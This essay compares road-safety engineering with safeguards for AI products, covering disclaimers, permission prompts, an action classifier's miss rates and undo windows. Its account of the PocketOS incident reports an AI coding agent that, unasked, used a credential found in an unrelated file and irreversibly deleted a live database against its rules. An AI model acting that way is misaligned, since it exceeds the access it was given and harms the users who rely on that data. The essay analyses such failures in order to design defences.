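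FHWA's current fact sheet gives wider ranges. It lists reductions "on two-lane rural roads" of 44 to 64 percent in head-on deaths and injuries with centre-line strips, and of 13 to 51 percent in run-off-road deaths and injuries with shoulder strips. These numbers match the NCHRP results, but three of them are for other kinds of road: the 64 percent is for urban roads, the 13 percent for freeways and the 51 percent for divided highways. For rural two-lane roads, the NCHRP estimates are 44 percent for centre-line strips and 29 percent for shoulder strips. *Safety Evaluation of Centerline Plus Shoulder Rumble Strips* cites a study of 80 miles of rural two-lane road in Mississippi, where using both kinds of strip together reduced the relevant crashes by 35 percent.

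Even the lower figures are impressive for a measure as simple as cutting grooves in the pavement. FHWA's *Longitudinal Rumble Strips and Stripes on Two-Lane Roads* reports benefits more than 100 times the cost in some analyses.

### Disclaimers

Many chatbots display a permanent reminder that they can make mistakes. Someone who wants a limerick sees the same reminder as a tenant who asks how long he has to contest an eviction notice. Nothing on the tenant's screen changes when the answer is wrong or when a mistake would make him lose his home.

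A disclaimer inside the reply could be more selective, since the model has the question as input. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models include one. They collected 500 medical questions of the kind patients type into search engines, covering symptoms, emergencies, drug safety, mental health and test results. Early in 2025 they put each question three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a reply as having a disclaimer if it made clear that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, but not if it only advised seeing a doctor.

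By this measure, disclaimers appeared in 26.3 percent of replies from the 2022 model, 12.4 percent from the 2023 models, 7.5 percent from the 2024 models and 0.97 percent from the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the strict definition excludes cautious replies that sent the patient to a doctor. The researchers also used the developer interface, so they would not have seen any permanent reminder in the consumer apps. All of these models are now old, but disclaimers clearly became less common between 2022 and 2025.

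Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall for medical images, from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. But in the same study, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of only four 2025 models tested on images, gave disclaimers for 69 percent of chest X-rays and about a quarter of mammograms and skin images, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.05 percent figure. The results for written questions are more dependable.

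The study counts disclaimers but does not test whether they change what patients do, so it cannot show that anyone is worse off without them. The older disclaimers were also poorly placed. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 81 percent of its replies about mental health but only 0.3 percent of those about drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer could poison someone. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical reply, adjusted to how serious the case is. The adjustment would make it more like a rumble strip, but a disclaimer in every reply would be another sign that regular users would probably learn to skip.

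### One dangerous command in a permission prompt

A permission prompt seems closer to a rumble strip because it appears just before an agent acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. But these requests also appeared before harmless actions, like rumble strips cut across the whole lane, and a long job could produce dozens or hundreds of prompts.

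Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment on how well people review these prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in a test environment. They knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

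The testers refused the command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic then compared them with auto mode, in which an action classifier checks the agent's actions and stops the risky ones. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The overlap between the two follows from the published totals:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
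| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

In this experiment, using both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. There would have been a good reason to keep both if the testers and the classifier had tended to catch different kinds of danger.

People also did worse later in a session. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. These figures are consistent with people tiring of prompts, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment compared different people and did not track any one person's attention over time.

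The 13.6 percent figure may well not apply to ordinary work. The testers had no project to lose and were being paid to get through a session, and someone whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. But people who know they are in a study often try harder, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so it does not compare how often people and the classifier wrongly stop harmless ones. Anthropic also sells the product and was explaining a decision to make auto mode the default. The result is strong evidence that people miss many dangerous commands in a stream of prompts, but weaker evidence of the exact rate. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

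### Which decisions people review

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in real use. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because even a perfectly careful person will approve nearly all the commands if nearly all of them are harmless. Showing that people also approve harmful commands requires a test like the planted command.

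The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. A plan describes the whole job, and the user is the best judge of whether it is the one he wanted. A single command may be hard to read, and refusing it interrupts work already under way. The contrast suggests that people do review decisions about what the agent should do, but mostly approve the individual steps without much scrutiny.

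If the agent first listed the folders it planned to delete, the firm owner who told it to clear out everything old could see that the company's tax records were among them. Fifty requests to approve individual delete commands would contain the same information, but she would be unlikely to read them.

But the 39 percent figure does not measure how many dangerous plans users catch. Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach or have thought of something to add. To find out whether people notice faults in a plan, researchers have to insert faults deliberately.

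### Questions that make people think first

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) did this with 214 people recruited online. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can continue, like a checklist in an operating theatre. Each participant reviewed five AI-written plans for writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews, along with the draft that followed from each plan. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft.

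The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group had to choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed there. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then gave written feedback, and the researchers checked whether it mentioned the error.

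People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The experiment gives some reason to prefer the assumptions question to the what-if question, but much less reason to prefer either to a plain button. Participants rated the what-if question as more helpful, so choosing a safeguard by user preference would have led to the worse of the two.

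A second analysis in the paper conflicts with the first. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues report that the assumptions group had lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group. They also report that the faulty plans were easier to judge correctly than the sound ones, another reversal of the first analysis. Scoring the answers backwards could explain both reversals, in which case the assumptions question would still look better than the control.

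Earlier studies were more encouraging. Ghosh and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people overrelied on AI less when they had to consider why its suggestion might be wrong than when they only saw its explanation. People often found the most effective designs the most frustrating. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks (2026)* also mentions this frustration, and notes that most of this research used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong answers. A letter drafted by AI, or an afternoon's work handed over to it, is harder to check.

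People in these experiments also saw the question every time. That made sense in Ghosh's study because most of the plans were faulty. But most plans would be fine in ordinary use, and users who had answered the same question 50 times might give it no more thought than they give a permission prompt.

### What an AI rumble strip would need

Rumble strips work because they detect when a vehicle leaves its lane, rarely give false alarms, and alert the driver in time to correct the mistake. Applying these three conditions to AI products is an inference from the road evidence, but it can be tested against figures from Claude Code's auto mode.

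The departure is the hardest part to detect, because the limit of what an agent may do depends on what its user meant, whereas a lane's edge is painted in the same place for every driver. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

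Some mistakes are hard for a product to detect. The bookkeeper who typed 2025 instead of 2024 got what she asked for, so comparing the agent's actions with her instructions would not reveal the error. Detecting it would require another clue, such as her having edited those invoices that morning. The tenant's case is harder. If the chatbot could detect that his deadline was wrong, it could give him the right one. Otherwise, the most it could do is detect that he was asking about a legal deadline and that it had no good source for the answer.

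Auto mode raises few false alarms. In a sample of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's own staff, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. Whether that is low enough depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous. At the measured rates, the classifier would stop about eight of them, along with about 40 harmless ones, so roughly one alarm in six would be real. If the user had to approve all 10,000 actions, one prompt in a thousand would involve a dangerous action. Road agencies also have to limit unnecessary noise, because people living nearby hear the strips. Where noise is a concern, FHWA suggests a quieter design with grooves in a smooth wave pattern, but cautions that its safety benefits need more study.

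Auto mode also leaves time to correct the mistake, because the check runs before the action. But it goes further than a rumble strip, which only warns the driver. The classifier stops the action and tells the agent why, and the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job, so the user may never need to step in. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Those requests are much rarer than the old prompts, which ought to make people read them more carefully, though neither of Anthropic's posts reports whether they do.

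How much time a driver has to correct also depends on what lies past the strip. On rural freeways, NCHRP found that strips closer to the lane prevented more injury crashes than strips farther out, perhaps because they alert drivers sooner and leave more shoulder to recover on. A driver who wakes late needs open ground as well. FHWA's *Chapter 6. Roadside Improvements* cites studies in which 80 percent of the vehicles that left the road stopped within 30 feet of it. An alert that reaches a bookkeeper a minute after the agent has deleted her invoices is useful only if she can still recover them.

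## Clear zones and undo: room to recover from a mistake

A clear zone is an unobstructed, traversable area beside the lanes that gives a straying driver room to recover. Similarly, an undo command in software gives a user time to reverse a mistake before it becomes permanent.

### What happens past the edge of the pavement

A car that leaves the road keeps going in roughly the same direction until it stops, turns or hits something. Suppose it leaves a flat, straight road at speed v and at an angle θ to the lane, and the driver brakes without steering. Before it stops, it will move sideways by:

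sideways distance = v² sin θ / (2μg)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, and μ measures how well the tyres grip the ground. These examples use a μ of 0.4, a plausible value for dry grass and about half that of dry pavement. A car that leaves the lane at 60 mph and an angle of 5 degrees stops about 26 feet from it, while at 10 degrees it stops about 52 feet away. At 40 mph and 10 degrees it stops about 23 feet away, because the distance depends on the square of the speed. Wet grass with half the grip would double all three distances. These figures are only illustrative, and a driver who steers back needs less room.

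Side slopes make steering back harder because gravity pulls the car downhill, and the tyres use some of their grip just to hold a straight course. With the same value of μ, holding that course takes about 60 percent of the grip on a 4:1 slope and more than 80 percent on a steeper 3:1 slope, which leaves little for braking or turning.

FHWA sorts roadside slopes into three groups by steepness. Slopes flatter than 4:1 are generally recoverable, meaning a driver can slow down, stop or regain control on them. A smooth slope between 4:1 and 3:1 is traversable but non-recoverable. The car will probably stay upright but continue to the bottom, so engineers have to leave a clear run-out area there. Anything steeper than 3:1 is non-traversable and does not count towards the clear zone, because the car may roll over.

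The shape of the ground matters as well as its steepness. A ditch can trap a wheel and steer the car into an obstacle further along, or overturn the car where the far bank begins. FHWA also warns about the "barnroof" design, in which a gentle slope beside the shoulder changes to a much steeper one. Builders use it to keep the earthworks within the land they own. Drivers who stop on the gentle slope can recover, but a car that reaches the steeper one will probably go to the bottom.

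### The 30-foot rule

Ross traces the Yellow Book's 30-foot rule mainly to the General Motors Proving Ground, where engineers had studied how far cars moved sideways after accidentally leaving the test track. In the studies behind the rule, only about 80 percent of vehicles stopped within that distance.

Trained test-track drivers in well-kept cars are a weak basis for a national standard. A member of the public may be drunk or asleep, or have worn tyres, and may brake late or not at all. That suggests a 30-foot clear zone was too narrow for ordinary roads. But test drivers may have left the track at higher speeds than most of the public would, which would make 30 feet too generous. Nobody could tell from the track data alone which difference mattered more.

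The General Motors track did have one advantage over public crash records, because more cars could run on its cleared roadsides until they stopped. *Development of Clear Recovery Area Guidelines* (Bligh, Kutela and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a car hits a tree or rolls over, it goes no farther, so crash records do not show how much room it would have needed.

Ross describes how 30 feet became an unofficial standard that highway agencies tried to meet whatever the alignment or condition of the road. It was too narrow beside some steep, fast roads and hard to justify on slow or quiet ones. FHWA's *Clear Zones* gives these examples, from the current *Roadside Design Guide*, of the variable widths that replaced it:

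| Road | Clear zone |
|---|---|
| Straight 60 mph highway, flat ground, 6,000 vehicles a day | 30 to 32 feet |
| 70 mph highway with steeper side slopes | 38 to 46 feet |
| Low-speed road with little traffic | 7 to 10 feet |

Engineers can widen the clear zone by up to 50 percent on the outside of a curve. For a 55 mph curve with a radius of 1,475 feet, the guide's multiplier is 1.3, so a 24-foot zone becomes about 31 feet. Traffic volume also affects the width, because fewer cars run off a quiet road and the same strip of cleared land protects fewer people there. Unlike speed and slope, traffic volume doesn't change how much room a car needs to stop.

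### How much a wider zone helps

In the 1990s, Ross asked how much an agency reduces the number and severity of crashes by clearing more land. He hoped that research project 17-11 would provide an answer.

Later studies do link wider and flatter roadsides to fewer crashes. FHWA's chapter on roadside improvements gives these estimates:

| Change | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|
| Obstacles moved from 3.3 to 16.7 feet away | 22% of all crashes |
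| Obstacles moved from 16.5 to 29.5 feet away | 44% of all crashes |
| Slope flattened from 3:1 to 4:1 | 42% of injury crashes |
| Slope flattened from 4:1 to 6:1 | 22% of injury crashes |

The slope results fit the mechanics, because the largest gain comes at the point where a driver can begin to recover. The width results are odder, because the second 13 feet of extra room appears to help more than the first. The first should help more if most straying cars stop fairly close to the road. These estimates also cover crashes of every type, including rear-end collisions, which a clear roadside can do little to prevent. Roads with wide roadsides tend to be newer and better built in other ways, which may explain part of the 44 percent. FHWA's source gives all four estimates its highest quality rating, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain, but the sizes are less so.

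Bligh and colleagues reported on a later phase of project 17-11 in 2024. They avoided the gaps in crash records by simulating more than two million departures from the road, with different vehicles, speeds, angles, slopes, ditches and driver reactions. They weighted the simulations by how common each combination was, which they estimated from real crashes. The resulting tool estimates the chance of a fatal or serious-injury crash for a given roadside.

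Bligh and colleagues also recommend a different target for the width, the distance at which the risk from the clear zone is no greater than the risk from a guardrail. This is more useful than a fixed share of vehicles because the agency would usually build a guardrail instead of a clear zone. However, the weights come from crashes, so they may give too much importance to fast, steep departures and too little to those in which the driver steered back unharmed.

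Records of harmless departures used to be scarce. Researchers in the 1960s and 1970s looked for tyre tracks in roadside soil, and their two main field studies contain fewer than 2,500 encroachments between them. *Roadside Encroachment Database and Analysis* (2025) brings together more than 100,000, including some from cars that carried recording equipment during ordinary driving. The larger dataset shows that drivers very often cross the edge line without leaving the pavement, which the old studies missed because a car leaves no track on a paved shoulder. The same research found 34 percent more encroachment-related crashes on medium curves than on straight road, and 264 percent more on tight ones, which supports making clear zones wider on curves.

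### Undo as recovery space

The AI counterpart of a clear zone is the time and scope in which someone can still reverse an action. Several existing safeguards fit this description, but the comparison is an inference, since the engineers who build undo features do not refer to roadsides.

| Safeguard | How it works | A mistake it would soften |
|---|---|---|
| Soft delete | The system hides the data but keeps it for a set period | The bookkeeper deletes the wrong year's drafts |
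| Staged changes | Changes wait in a draft until the user applies them | An agent's tidying-up would remove a live database |
| Version history | The system keeps earlier copies of a file | An agent rewrites a contract badly |
| Separate test environment | The agent works on a copy | An agent's attempted repair breaks the program |
| Narrow credentials | The agent's access covers only what the task needs | The firm owner's agent can open only the receipts folder |
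| Delayed sending | The system holds a message before it goes out | The widower rereads his resignation letter in the morning |

Soft delete and version history give people more time to notice a mistake, while narrow credentials and test environments limit how much damage an agent can do. A product needs some of each, because a month to restore files won't help retrieve copies the agent has already emailed to a customer.

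Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, made this case for AI agents in 2024 with a prototype called GoEx. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action by its result than to approve it beforehand. They proposed an undo function for actions that software can reverse, and limits on the possible damage from those it cannot. The experiment with planted commands in Claude Code somewhat supports their argument, since most testers missed the danger when they saw only the text of a command, but it does not show that they would have noticed the damage afterwards.

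By 2026 ordinary hosting companies were selling these features for use with agents. Railway, which runs other firms' software and databases, lists changes to a project so that the user can review them before they take effect. Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026) announced isolated virtual computers for agents to work on. The user can save a checkpoint, copy the machine to try several approaches at once, and destroy it afterwards. Customers can also connect these machines to their private network so that an agent can work with existing databases, but a mistake in the test machine can then reach live data.

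### PocketOS, 24 April 2026

Railway had learned about the problem from a customer, PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a post on X, and Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied on the company's blog. They disagree about some of the causes but agree on the main events.

On Friday 24 April 2026, PocketOS was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the software that customers do not use, when its login details did not work. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of storage.

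To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that a program sends to another company's system to show that it has permission to act. The agent searched and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for his services, but it could also be used to delete any volume in his account.

The agent sent Railway a single command to delete a volume. Railway's system checked the token and carried out the command at once, without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, not just test data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

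The backups appeared to be gone too. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy he could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

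The data could be recovered. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) explains that the command had only made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane, according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Two days had passed by the time the data was restored, according to *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* (Computing).

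The repair took half an hour once someone with the right access began it. PocketOS's data had been recoverable all along, but Crane could neither see that nor restore it himself, and his customers worked through Saturday as if the data no longer existed.

Railway already had a better safeguard in its dashboard. When a person deleted a volume there, the company kept the data for 48 hours and let the customer undo the deletion. Commands sent through the API skipped this delay, even though a program could use them to delete a database in seconds. Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced that API deletions would get the same 48-hour delay, and Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays the deletion of backups.

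### Whose mistakes were they?

Crane's part is the closest to ordinary user error. He kept a powerful token in a file that the agent could read, and his only usable backup outside the deleted volume was three months old. But he did not know how powerful the token was, and he says Railway gave no warning when he created it. Abdelwahab largely concedes this, writing that the screen did not make the choice of access level obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

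Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer token existed. Crane says every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab lists several kinds, including one that works for a single project and can be limited to part of it, such as staging. Crane seems to be wrong about that. But the narrower tokens only restrict where a token works, and Crane needed one that could only change web addresses. If those addresses belonged to the live service, as seems likely, a token limited to that service could still have deleted its database.

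The agent made a different mistake. It guessed that the volume belonged only to staging, used a credential that nobody had given it for the task, and chose an irreversible step to fix a login problem. When Crane later asked it to explain, it replied that it had "guessed instead of verifying". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions against treating this as a real confession, since models generate text from patterns and tend to produce answers that please the person asking. The sequence of commands is better evidence of what went wrong than the agent's explanation.

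The agent did have written rules, and the one it quoted banned destructive commands in git, a system for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked for them. The rule did not mention databases, though a sensible reader would apply the same principle to them. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the host has to enforce limits in its own systems.

Railway's mistakes were in the design of its service. It allowed permanent deletion with one command, issued tokens with more power than customers expected, and could not promptly tell Crane whether his data still existed. Crane lost a weekend to these failings and is angry mostly about them, so his account is hardly neutral. Railway also had a reputation to protect. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with full permissions had called an old part of the system, which is accurate but emphasizes the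 customer's agent over the missing delay.

If Railway had applied its 48-hour delay to the API, Crane's stored token and the agent's bad guess would have done much less harm. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, and he could have pressed undo instead. The strongest argument for recovery space is that it would have worked here without anyone deciding whether Crane or the agent was more to blame.

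We can't tell from one case how often such deletions happen. In *Poll*, Sutter reports regularly hearing from people in different industries about agents that deleted live data or acted after being explicitly told not to. These are anecdotes, and people are more likely to talk about disasters than uneventful work, but they suggest that PocketOS was not an isolated case.

Railway has also tried to keep agents away from powerful tokens. Its newer connection for AI tools uses short-lived credentials and lets the customer choose which projects the agent can reach. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project or find an old token on the user's disk, as the agent at PocketOS did. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in claiming that the connection's fixed set of tools prevents an agent from going rogue.

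### How long should an undo window be?

Forty-eight hours was ample for PocketOS, where the service failed at once, but it may be too short for mistakes that take longer to notice. The bookkeeper who deleted the 2025 drafts might discover the error only at the end of the month, when a client asks why no invoice has arrived. The window can also fall over a weekend. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, and a 48-hour window starting then would close on Sunday afternoon, before many offices reopen.

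An undo window can save at most the share of mistaken deletions that someone notices before it closes. The 30-foot rule for roadsides amounted to choosing the width at which the equivalent share was about 80 percent. A software company could set its undo window in the same way if it knew how the share of mistaken deletions people notice grows with time.

A company's records of past undos would mislead it about how long the undo window should be, for the same reason that crash records are misleading. If customers have only 48 hours, every successful undo will fall within 48 hours, even if many people discover their mistake in the third week. The company would also have to count requests that came too late. It should expect many undos within seconds, much as drivers often touch the edge line and steer back. Those help measure how often people slip, but they reveal little about the right length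 for the window.

A longer window helps with some errors more than others. Railway's soft delete covers whole volumes, so it does not help if an agent writes the wrong price on 10,000 orders in a volume that still exists. The customer then needs the database as it was before the change. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) describes a command that builds a second database from a chosen moment, such as 30 minutes ago, and leaves the current one untouched. The customer can compare the two and copy back what was lost, while keeping valid changes made since.

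The comparison gets harder with time, because people and programs go on using the bad data. An order with the wrong price leads to a wrong invoice, then a wrong tax figure. eterDB's *Postgres with undo* advertises a database that records which later changes relied on the faulty one, so the user can reverse them together. The company also promises to keep its history permanently, so a user can reverse a change weeks later. These are the vendor's own claims, and even if they are true, the database cannot detect that an employee read the wrong figure off the screen and quoted it to a customer over the phone.

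Recovery therefore gets harder with time, as it does for a driver on a slope that gets steeper further from the road. The bookkeeper who notices the mistake within an hour can restore her drafts. After three weeks she may have reused the invoice numbers, and restoring the old drafts would create duplicates to sort out by hand.

Storing deleted data indefinitely costs money, as roadside land does, and it carries a privacy risk. Some users delete a private conversation or a former patient's records because they want them gone. During a long undo window, the company still holds that data, and a thief could steal it. A product could offer a short window for these deletions and a longer one for business records, provided that an agent cannot choose immediate deletion on its own.

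A firm that depends on its records should also keep a recent copy with a different company from the one that holds the original. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), copies in other Google regions did not stop the deletion, and only a backup with another company saved the data. In May 2026 Google blocked Railway's account, which took Railway's service offline. Customers cannot use Railway's undo button while Railway is down.

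### Harms with no clear zone

Some actions cannot be undone, and the clearest example is leaking a secret. On 21 October 2026 Railway disclosed that an intruder might have read its customers' stored passwords and access keys. This was an attack, so the comparison with straying drivers does not cover it, but the consequences would be the same if an agent accidentally pasted a password into a public web page. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, explains that customers of Prisma, a database company, had to replace their passwords completely, because creating a new one did not disable the old one. Until they did, anyone with the old password could read and change the whole database.

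A leaked password can be changed, but if an agent sends a client's medical history to the wrong address, the disclosure can't be undone. The sender can ask the recipient to delete the message, but can't be sure the recipient hasn't read it or kept a copy.

Email programs that offer "undo send" hold each message for a few seconds so the sender can cancel it before it leaves. A longer delay could help the widower who resigned in the night, if the product offered to send his letter at nine the next morning. But a report of a gas leak can't wait until morning, so a product could not delay every message. It would have to distinguish urgent messages from ones that can wait, or ask the sender.

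Advice is even harder to undo, because the harm happens outside the product, where version history can't reverse it. A later correction could have stopped the Florida pastor from continuing to follow the advice he blames for his embolism, but it could not have restored the time when a doctor might have treated him.

Where a road has no space for a clear zone, engineers consider a barrier. The closest equivalent in an AI product is a refusal or a filter. But users sometimes have time between getting advice and acting on it, and that time can serve as a clear zone. The tenant who asks about his eviction notice may still have ten days to respond. If the chatbot gives him a legal aid office's telephone number along with the deadline, and tells him to call that day, he may find out that the deadline is wrong while he can still file.

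## Barriers and breakaway posts, refusals and filters

A guardrail is the obvious remedy for a tree or bridge pier that cars might hit, but highway engineers are supposed to consider four others first. TxDOT's *Roadside Design*, part of the Texas transportation department's design guidance, gives this order for existing roads:

1. Remove the obstacle.
2. Redesign it so that a car can safely drive over it.
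3. Move it to a place where cars are less likely to hit it.
4. Make it break away.
5. Shield it with a barrier or a crash cushion.
6. Mark it, which requires a design waiver.

For example, Iowa's transportation department says a crew can cut off an old structure flush with the ground, flatten a steep slope, or fit a safety grate over a culvert opening. Marking an obstacle doesn't make it less dangerous to hit, which is presumably why Texas designers need a waiver to only mark it.

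### When a barrier is justified

A barrier is itself an obstacle, as Prisk argued in 1967. TxDOT therefore allows one only if it is less of an obstacle than the thing it shields, or if treating that thing another way would cost too much. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Guardrail 101* gives the same rule without the exception for cost.

The number of crashes matters as well as their severity. A guardrail is longer than the tree behind it and closer to traffic, so more cars hit it. Suppose that over 20 years one car would hit the tree if there were no rail, but six would hit the rail. The rail reduces total harm only if the average rail crash does less than a sixth as much harm as the tree crash.

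Barriers can kill people. The National Academies' *Performance Evaluation of Guardrail End Treatments* lists American deaths by the object that did the most harm in the crash. In 2015, 3,605 vehicle occupants died in crashes where that object was a tree, 405 where it was a guardrail along its length, and 99 where it was a guardrail's end. These totals do not show how dangerous each object is to hit, because the number of harmless impacts is unknown; a driver who scrapes a rail and continues home may never report it.

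A barrier can also become more dangerous with age. FHWA's *FAQs* warn against most uses of weathering steel, which is meant to form a protective layer of rust. Salt spray can stop that layer from forming, and the rail may corrode until it is more dangerous than the hazard it was meant to protect drivers from.

### Posts, rails, walls and cushions

A sign has to stand up in a gale but give way to a car. In the 1960s researchers at the Texas Transportation Institute, where Ross later worked, developed a practical design called the slip base. The post ends near the ground in a steel plate, which is bolted to a matching plate on the foundation. Wind pushes on the sign high up, and the bolts keep the post from tipping over. A car hits the post low down and pushes the upper plate sideways. If the force overcomes the friction between the plates, the upper plate slides away, the bolts release, and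 the post swings clear.

The design depends on careful installation, because bolts can be too tight for the plates to slip, according to the design podcast 99% Invisible. According to *Sign Supports*, a federal guide, a rectangular base with four bolts acts like a rigid post when a car hits it from the side, while a triangular base with three bolts works from any direction.

The most common guardrail is the W-beam, a steel rail with a W-shaped cross-section. ADOT, Arizona's transportation department, explains that the posts move back and rotate when a car hits the rail. The rail, anchored at both ends, stretches and turns the car until the car is moving parallel to it.

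To do this, the rail has to stop only the car's sideways motion. A car that hits it at 62 mph and an angle of 25 degrees is moving sideways at about 26 mph. That motion accounts for about 18 percent (sin² 25°) of the car's kinetic energy, whereas a tree might have to stop the car completely. Even so, FHWA says a rail 27¾ inches high is at its performance limit when a large pickup hits it at that speed and angle, so the agency does not allow crews to straighten and reuse a bent rail.

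A concrete barrier hardly moves, so its shape has to redirect the car. The New Jersey barrier has a sloping lower face that ends 13 inches above the pavement and a nearly vertical face above it. McDevitt's *Basics of Concrete Barriers* explains that when a car hits at a shallow angle, its tyres ride up the lower slope, which limits damage to the bodywork. At a steeper angle, the bumper hits the upper face and slides upwards, then the wheel reaches the lower slope and compresses the suspension. Lifting the car reduces its tyres' grip on the pavement, which makes the car easier to turn.

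Too much lift can roll the car over. An earlier General Motors barrier changed slope 15 inches above the road, and small cars of the 1970s, such as the Chevrolet Vega, tended to roll over after hitting it in crash tests. Highway agencies stopped using it. The later F-shape changes slope at 10 inches and lifts cars less. McDevitt calls it clearly superior to the New Jersey barrier, but states were slow to adopt it because the older shape also passed the tests and contractors had already paid for the forms.

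A wall with a single steep slope rarely makes a car roll over, but the car's occupants feel the full force of the impact. FHWA now prefers this design for fast roads, partly because many cars have side airbags.

Crash cushions protect people from objects they might hit head-on, such as the end of a concrete wall. Many contain steel drums, foam or honeycomb that crushes on impact, so the car stops over a longer distance. If a car travelling at speed v stops over a distance d, its average deceleration is v²/2d. A car that stops from 62 mph in 2 feet decelerates at an average of about 64 times the acceleration due to gravity, but stopping in 20 feet reduces that to about 6.4 times.

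Barrels of sand instead slow a car by taking on some of its momentum. If the car carries the sand along, a 4,000-pound car travelling at 60 mph slows to about 55 mph after hitting 400 pounds of sand. Three more barrels holding 700, 1,400 and 2,100 pounds would slow it to about 28 mph. The lighter barrels come first to limit each jolt. A car coming from the opposite direction would hit the heaviest barrel first and lose about 21 mph at once, and FHWA warns that this could exceed its limits for occupants.

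### The trouble with guardrail ends

A guardrail works because it is strong along its length, but that strength makes its end dangerous. *Forgiving roadsides design guide* (La Torre, 2013) cites a European database with 41 crashes in which a barrier was the only obstacle. Cars hit the end of the barrier in 14 of them, although the ends are only a small part of a barrier's length.

Highway departments began burying the blunt ends, as Stonex had proposed, by twisting the rail down to the ground. This stopped the rail from piercing the car but created a ramp. In a 1990 memo, FHWA said the poorer turned-down designs would make almost any passenger car or pickup vault or roll over. Improved versions still made mid-size vehicles vault or roll over in high-speed tests.

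The next common design, the breakaway cable terminal, was supposed to curve away from the road. Ross reports that crews often installed it without the curve, with "alarmingly injurious" results. It also performed poorly with small cars. In 1994 FHWA called for blunt ends to be replaced and discontinued turned-down ends and breakaway cable terminals.

Many newer guardrail ends absorb energy. In a head-on crash, a steel head slides along the rail, flattens it and pushes it away from the car, which slows to a stop. The U.S. Department of Transportation explains that in an angled crash the head may instead swing aside like a gate and let the car pass behind the rail. The ground behind the rail has to be clear, so even a good end needs some of the recovery space that the barrier was meant to replace.

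Chitturi, Bremer and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical In-Service Safety Performance Evaluation of Guardrail End Treatments*, counted crashes into guardrail ends on Wisconsin state highways from 2005 to 2013. Their totals allow a rough comparison between turned-down ends and the SKT, an energy-absorbing design:

| End | Crashes | Known or possible injury, or death | Death or incapacitating injury |
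|---|---|---|---|
| Turned-down | 203 | 82 (40%) | 27 (13%) |
| SKT | 407 | 131 (32%) | 39 (10%) |

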